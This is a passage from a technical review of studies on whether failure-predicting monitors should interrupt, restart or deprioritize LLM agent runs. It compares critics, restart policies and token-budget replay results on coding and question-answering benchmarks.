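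In nearly all the ruined runs, the agent would have answered correctly within its first two steps. Asked which star of the sitcom "Roseanne" appears in "Scream 2", the agent had the right answer at once. The critic interrupted, the agent started a search, the critic interrupted that too, and the run ended without an answer. The share of MiniMax's HotpotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

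Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring p, r and d in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks. Their ALFWorld pilot with Qwen gave p = 0.89, r = 0.12 and d = 0.56. These values put the threshold at 0.82, below p, which implies a gain. Undoing actions raised success by 4.7 points in the pilot but by only 1.1 to 2.1 points on all 202 tasks. The pilot had so few successes that its estimate of d is very uncertain. The published totals for HotpotQA and GAIA are puzzling because they list 66 rescued and 31 ruined runs for Qwen, which would be a net gain, but Qwen's success rate fell on both benchmarks. The success rates in the table are therefore stronger evidence than the estimates of r and d for each agent.

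Agents also correct many errors without help. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents that operate computers and websites. The agents recovered from 725 of them, typically within two steps on desktop tasks and three on the web. An early correction may therefore interrupt an agent that was about to fix the problem. Duan and colleagues trained a predictor on the text and screenshots up to the error, and it identified 59% to 75% of the errors that would persist, depending on the agent. They didn't test whether intervening on those errors helps.

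### The limit with perfect prediction

Vasudev and colleagues also calculated that a perfect critic, interrupting only the runs that were going to fail, would raise success on HotpotQA by 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. These gains are small because the agents rarely recovered from a failing run after an interruption. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would gain 6.7 to 11 points.

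A larger critic, with 14 billion parameters, didn't predict better than the small one. Its AUROC was 0.905 with the same training settings and 0.927 in the best of four configurations, compared with 0.936 for the small critic. Vasudev and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which came from only two benchmarks.

Restarting a run has a similar trade-off, where the rescue rate is the chance that a new attempt succeeds with the remaining budget. In an example equivalent to one in Jain and Vedam (2026), *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, 50 of 100 runs would succeed, and a monitor that is 90% accurate flags 45 of the failures and 5 of the successes.

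| Chance that a new attempt succeeds | Failures rescued | Successes lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 80% | 36 | 1 | +35 |

The monitor is equally accurate in every row. In practice, the failures it flags will often be on hard tasks, where a new attempt is also likely to fail.

The right moment to restart also differs between models. On seven coding tasks with a budget of 30 model calls, Jain and Vedam compared restarting after 16 calls with letting the run continue. Restarting raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate by 2.3 points, a gain they traced to a single failed run. It lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate by 42 points, because many of that model's successes came after call 16.

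### Replaying recorded runs under a token budget

A user with many tasks and a fixed number of tokens can also choose the tasks more carefully. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared this with stopping runs early, using the two coding models' ten recorded attempts at each of 500 tasks.

The replay needs no new model calls. A policy picks a task, and the replay draws one of that task's recorded runs at random. It then subtracts the run's tokens from the budget and reveals whether the run succeeded. Solved tasks leave the pool. The score is the number of tasks solved when the budget runs out.

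The simplest policy, round-robin, attempts the tasks in turn. The main alternative, Thompson sampling, starts with an estimate of each task's success rate from another model's results. If the other model solved a task in eight of ten attempts, the starting estimate is a Beta(9, 3) distribution, with a mean of 0.75. One success in ten gives Beta(2, 10), with a mean of 0.17. The policy draws a random success rate from each task's distribution, divides it by the task's average token use, attempts the task with the highest result and updates that task's distribution with the outcome.

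With a budget of 2 million tokens, Thompson sampling solved 162 tasks with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, compared with 53 for round-robin and 172.9 for a policy that knew every task's true success rate. Ranking the tasks once by the other model's success rate and token use solved slightly more than Thompson sampling, 166.6. This works because the same tasks tend to be hard for both models, whose success rates have a correlation of 0.86.

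The advantage over round-robin is partly artificial, because the better policies knew each task's average token use from the complete record, which a new user would not have. Every policy also learned after each run whether the task was solved. The gain also comes from favoring quick, easy tasks, so a user who most needs the hard tasks solved would gain less. Thompson sampling used about 12,000 tokens per solved task, while the median run in these data has 36,000. Starting from estimates made in a different setting can also hurt. On SWE-rebench, with 2 million tokens, a policy that started from other models' results solved 46.1 tasks, compared with 52.5 when it started with no information.

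Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then added a monitor that could stop a run after five turns, based on the run's visible behaviour. They chose its thresholds on half of the tasks and tested it on the other half with Laguna-XS.2. In the replay, only the tokens a stopped run had used counted towards the budget. Thompson sampling still solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks with the monitor than without it, depending on the budget, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Using the monitor without choosing tasks solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than Thompson sampling and no more than round-robin.

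One study simulated monitors with a chosen within-task AUROC to find out how good a monitor would have to be for stopping or correcting a run to help. Within-task AUROC compares only attempts at the same task.

| Situation | Within-task AUROC needed |
|---|---|
| Laguna, 10 million tokens | about 0.84 |
| Laguna, 5 million tokens | about 0.93 |
| Laguna, monitor errors mostly on hard tasks | about 0.90 to 1.00 |
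| SWE-rebench, 2 to 10 million tokens | even perfect prediction doesn't help |
| Early monitors as measured | 0.50 to 0.55 |

The requirement is probably stricter at small budgets because the policy attempts mostly tasks with a high predicted chance of success, which leaves few failing runs to stop. On SWE-rebench, a perfect monitor helped only at 25 million tokens. All these thresholds depend on the benchmark and come from replayed runs, not from stopping live agents.

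### Savings from a later alarm

Other results look much more favorable to stopping runs. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called FailFast, which reads the task description and the agent's last eight steps. Like the critic of Vasudev and colleagues, it is a 0.6-billion-parameter model that reads text. Its training labels included the final outcome and how many of the required tests the code passed along the way. Runs last at most 100 steps, and the monitor raises no alarm in the first 20.

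With thresholds set to stop about 5% of successful runs, FailFast saved 20.4% of the tokens on SWE-bench Verified for Qwen3.6-27B, the model whose runs it was trained on, and 14.6% to 16.0% for three other models. It stopped 67 of 500 Qwen3.6-27B runs, 51 that would have failed and 16 that would have succeeded. This lowered the success rate from 66.6% to 63.4% but used about 16% fewer tokens per solved task. A control based only on step count saved 11.4%, more than half as much as FailFast, because failing runs tend to be long.

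Timing may explain part of the conflict with the replay, whose monitor acted after five turns. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed the within-task signal in 67,074 coding runs.

| Tokens so far | Within-task AUROC | Runs still going |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | about 0.50 | nearly all |
| 30,000 | 0.52 | 93% |
| 40,000 | 0.54 | 69% |
| 60,000 | 0.56 | 23% |

An adapted version of the FailFast monitor, tested at 20,000 tokens on 32,406 runs, had a within-task AUROC of 0.50. This version lacked the training on intermediate test results, so the original may do better. A late alarm can use more information, but 0.56 is still far below 0.84.

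The two experiments also measure success differently. FailFast's savings, like those of Ruan and colleagues' cascade in the crafting game, are relative to running every task once to the end. By that measure, a monitor saves tokens by stopping runs on hard tasks, even if it cannot distinguish between attempts at the same task. The best policies in the replay already avoid hard tasks, so such a monitor would save little more there.

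Wang and colleagues' restart results suggest that FailFast's alarms mostly mark hard tasks. At a looser setting, FailFast stopped 194 of the 500 Qwen3.6-27B runs, 80 of which would have succeeded. These counts are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Action after the alarm | Failures rescued (of 114) | Successes lost (of 80) | Successes among the 194 | Success rate, all 500 | Extra tokens |
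|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the run continue | 0 | 0 | 80 | 66.6% | none |
| Start again from nothing | 23 | 22 | 81 | 66.8% | 18.2% |
| Start again with the old edits available | 33 | 7 | 106 | 71.8% | 43.8% |

New attempts at the same tasks succeeded 81 times, compared with 80 for the stopped runs if they had been left alone. The difference would have been clearly larger if the monitor had picked out unlucky attempts. Chance alone could shift it by about 13 runs, so a modest signal remains possible. There is a hint of one for the weaker Qwen3.5-9B. At a stricter setting, new attempts succeeded for 37 of its 167 stopped runs, compared with 24 if those runs had been left alone.

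The clear gain came from keeping the stopped run's edits, which a new attempt could inspect, apply or discard. This saved most of the runs that would have succeeded if the monitor had not stopped them. It also used about a third more tokens per solved task, so it suits users who want more tasks solved and can accept the extra tokens.

Restarting from scratch looks worse still when both attempts share one token budget. In a replay by Srinivasan and colleagues, continuing a run solved more tasks and used fewer tokens than restarting it after 20,000 tokens in 216 of 224 combinations of budget, threshold, agent and restart policy. With a cap of 75,000 tokens, SWE-agent with Qwen3.5 solved 28.7% of its tasks by continuing and 20.7% with restarts chosen by a predictor, because the new attempt had to repeat the exploration with only 55,000 tokens left. The predictor's restarts beat random ones by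 2.0 points for this agent, but 1.7 of those points came from not restarting runs on easy tasks.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) finds that restarts help when failing runs restart early and successful runs rarely restart. Language models acting as judges flagged failing runs late and also flagged successful ones.

### Matching the signal to the decision

The same forecast can be good enough for one decision and useless for another.

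| Decision | Information needed | Suitable signal |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the task | Whether this agent can solve it at all | Task difficulty, from the prompt, earlier attempts or another model's results |
| Spend more on the task | The chance that another attempt succeeds, and its cost | Calibrated estimates for each task |
| Stop the run | Whether a new attempt would do better with the remaining budget | A strong within-task signal, early in the run |
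| Ask a person | Whether the next action is wrong, or an error will persist | A signal about the particular action, with few false alarms |
| Retry at the end | Whether the finished result is wrong | Test results, or the agent's confidence at the last turn |

A difficulty score is most useful before the run begins. If a monitor detects only task difficulty, stopping a run after 20,000 tokens has the same effect as skipping the task, except that the user has already paid for those tokens. Pooled AUROC is a reasonable measure of a score used to decide which tasks to skip, and a probe on the prompt's hidden states may be enough to produce that score.

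Choosing which tasks get a second attempt requires probabilities as well as a ranking. If the agent solves a task with probability q on each independent attempt, a second attempt helps only when the first fails and the second succeeds, which happens with probability q(1 − q). That is 0.09 for q = 0.9, 0.25 for q = 0.5 and about 0.05 for q = 0.05. Extra attempts therefore help most on tasks the agent solves about half the time, and a forecaster that ranks tasks correctly but gives inaccurate probabilities could assign them to the wrong tasks.

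If the system pauses the agent, keeps its state and asks a person what to do, a false alarm need not ruin the run. This brings d close to zero and lowers the threshold d/(r + d), but each alarm takes up the person's time. The probes for wrong tool calls fit this decision best because they score a specific action, though their false alarms would use up much of the person's time.

Retrying after a run ends avoids interrupting it, and stated confidence is most informative at that point. But the user then has two results and must choose one, which requires telling apart attempts at the same task. Vasudev and colleagues tested their critic on HotpotQA tasks where one attempt had succeeded and another had failed. It picked the right attempt for 7 of 11 tasks with GLM and 2 of 8 with Qwen, but these are too few tasks to tell whether it does better than guessing.
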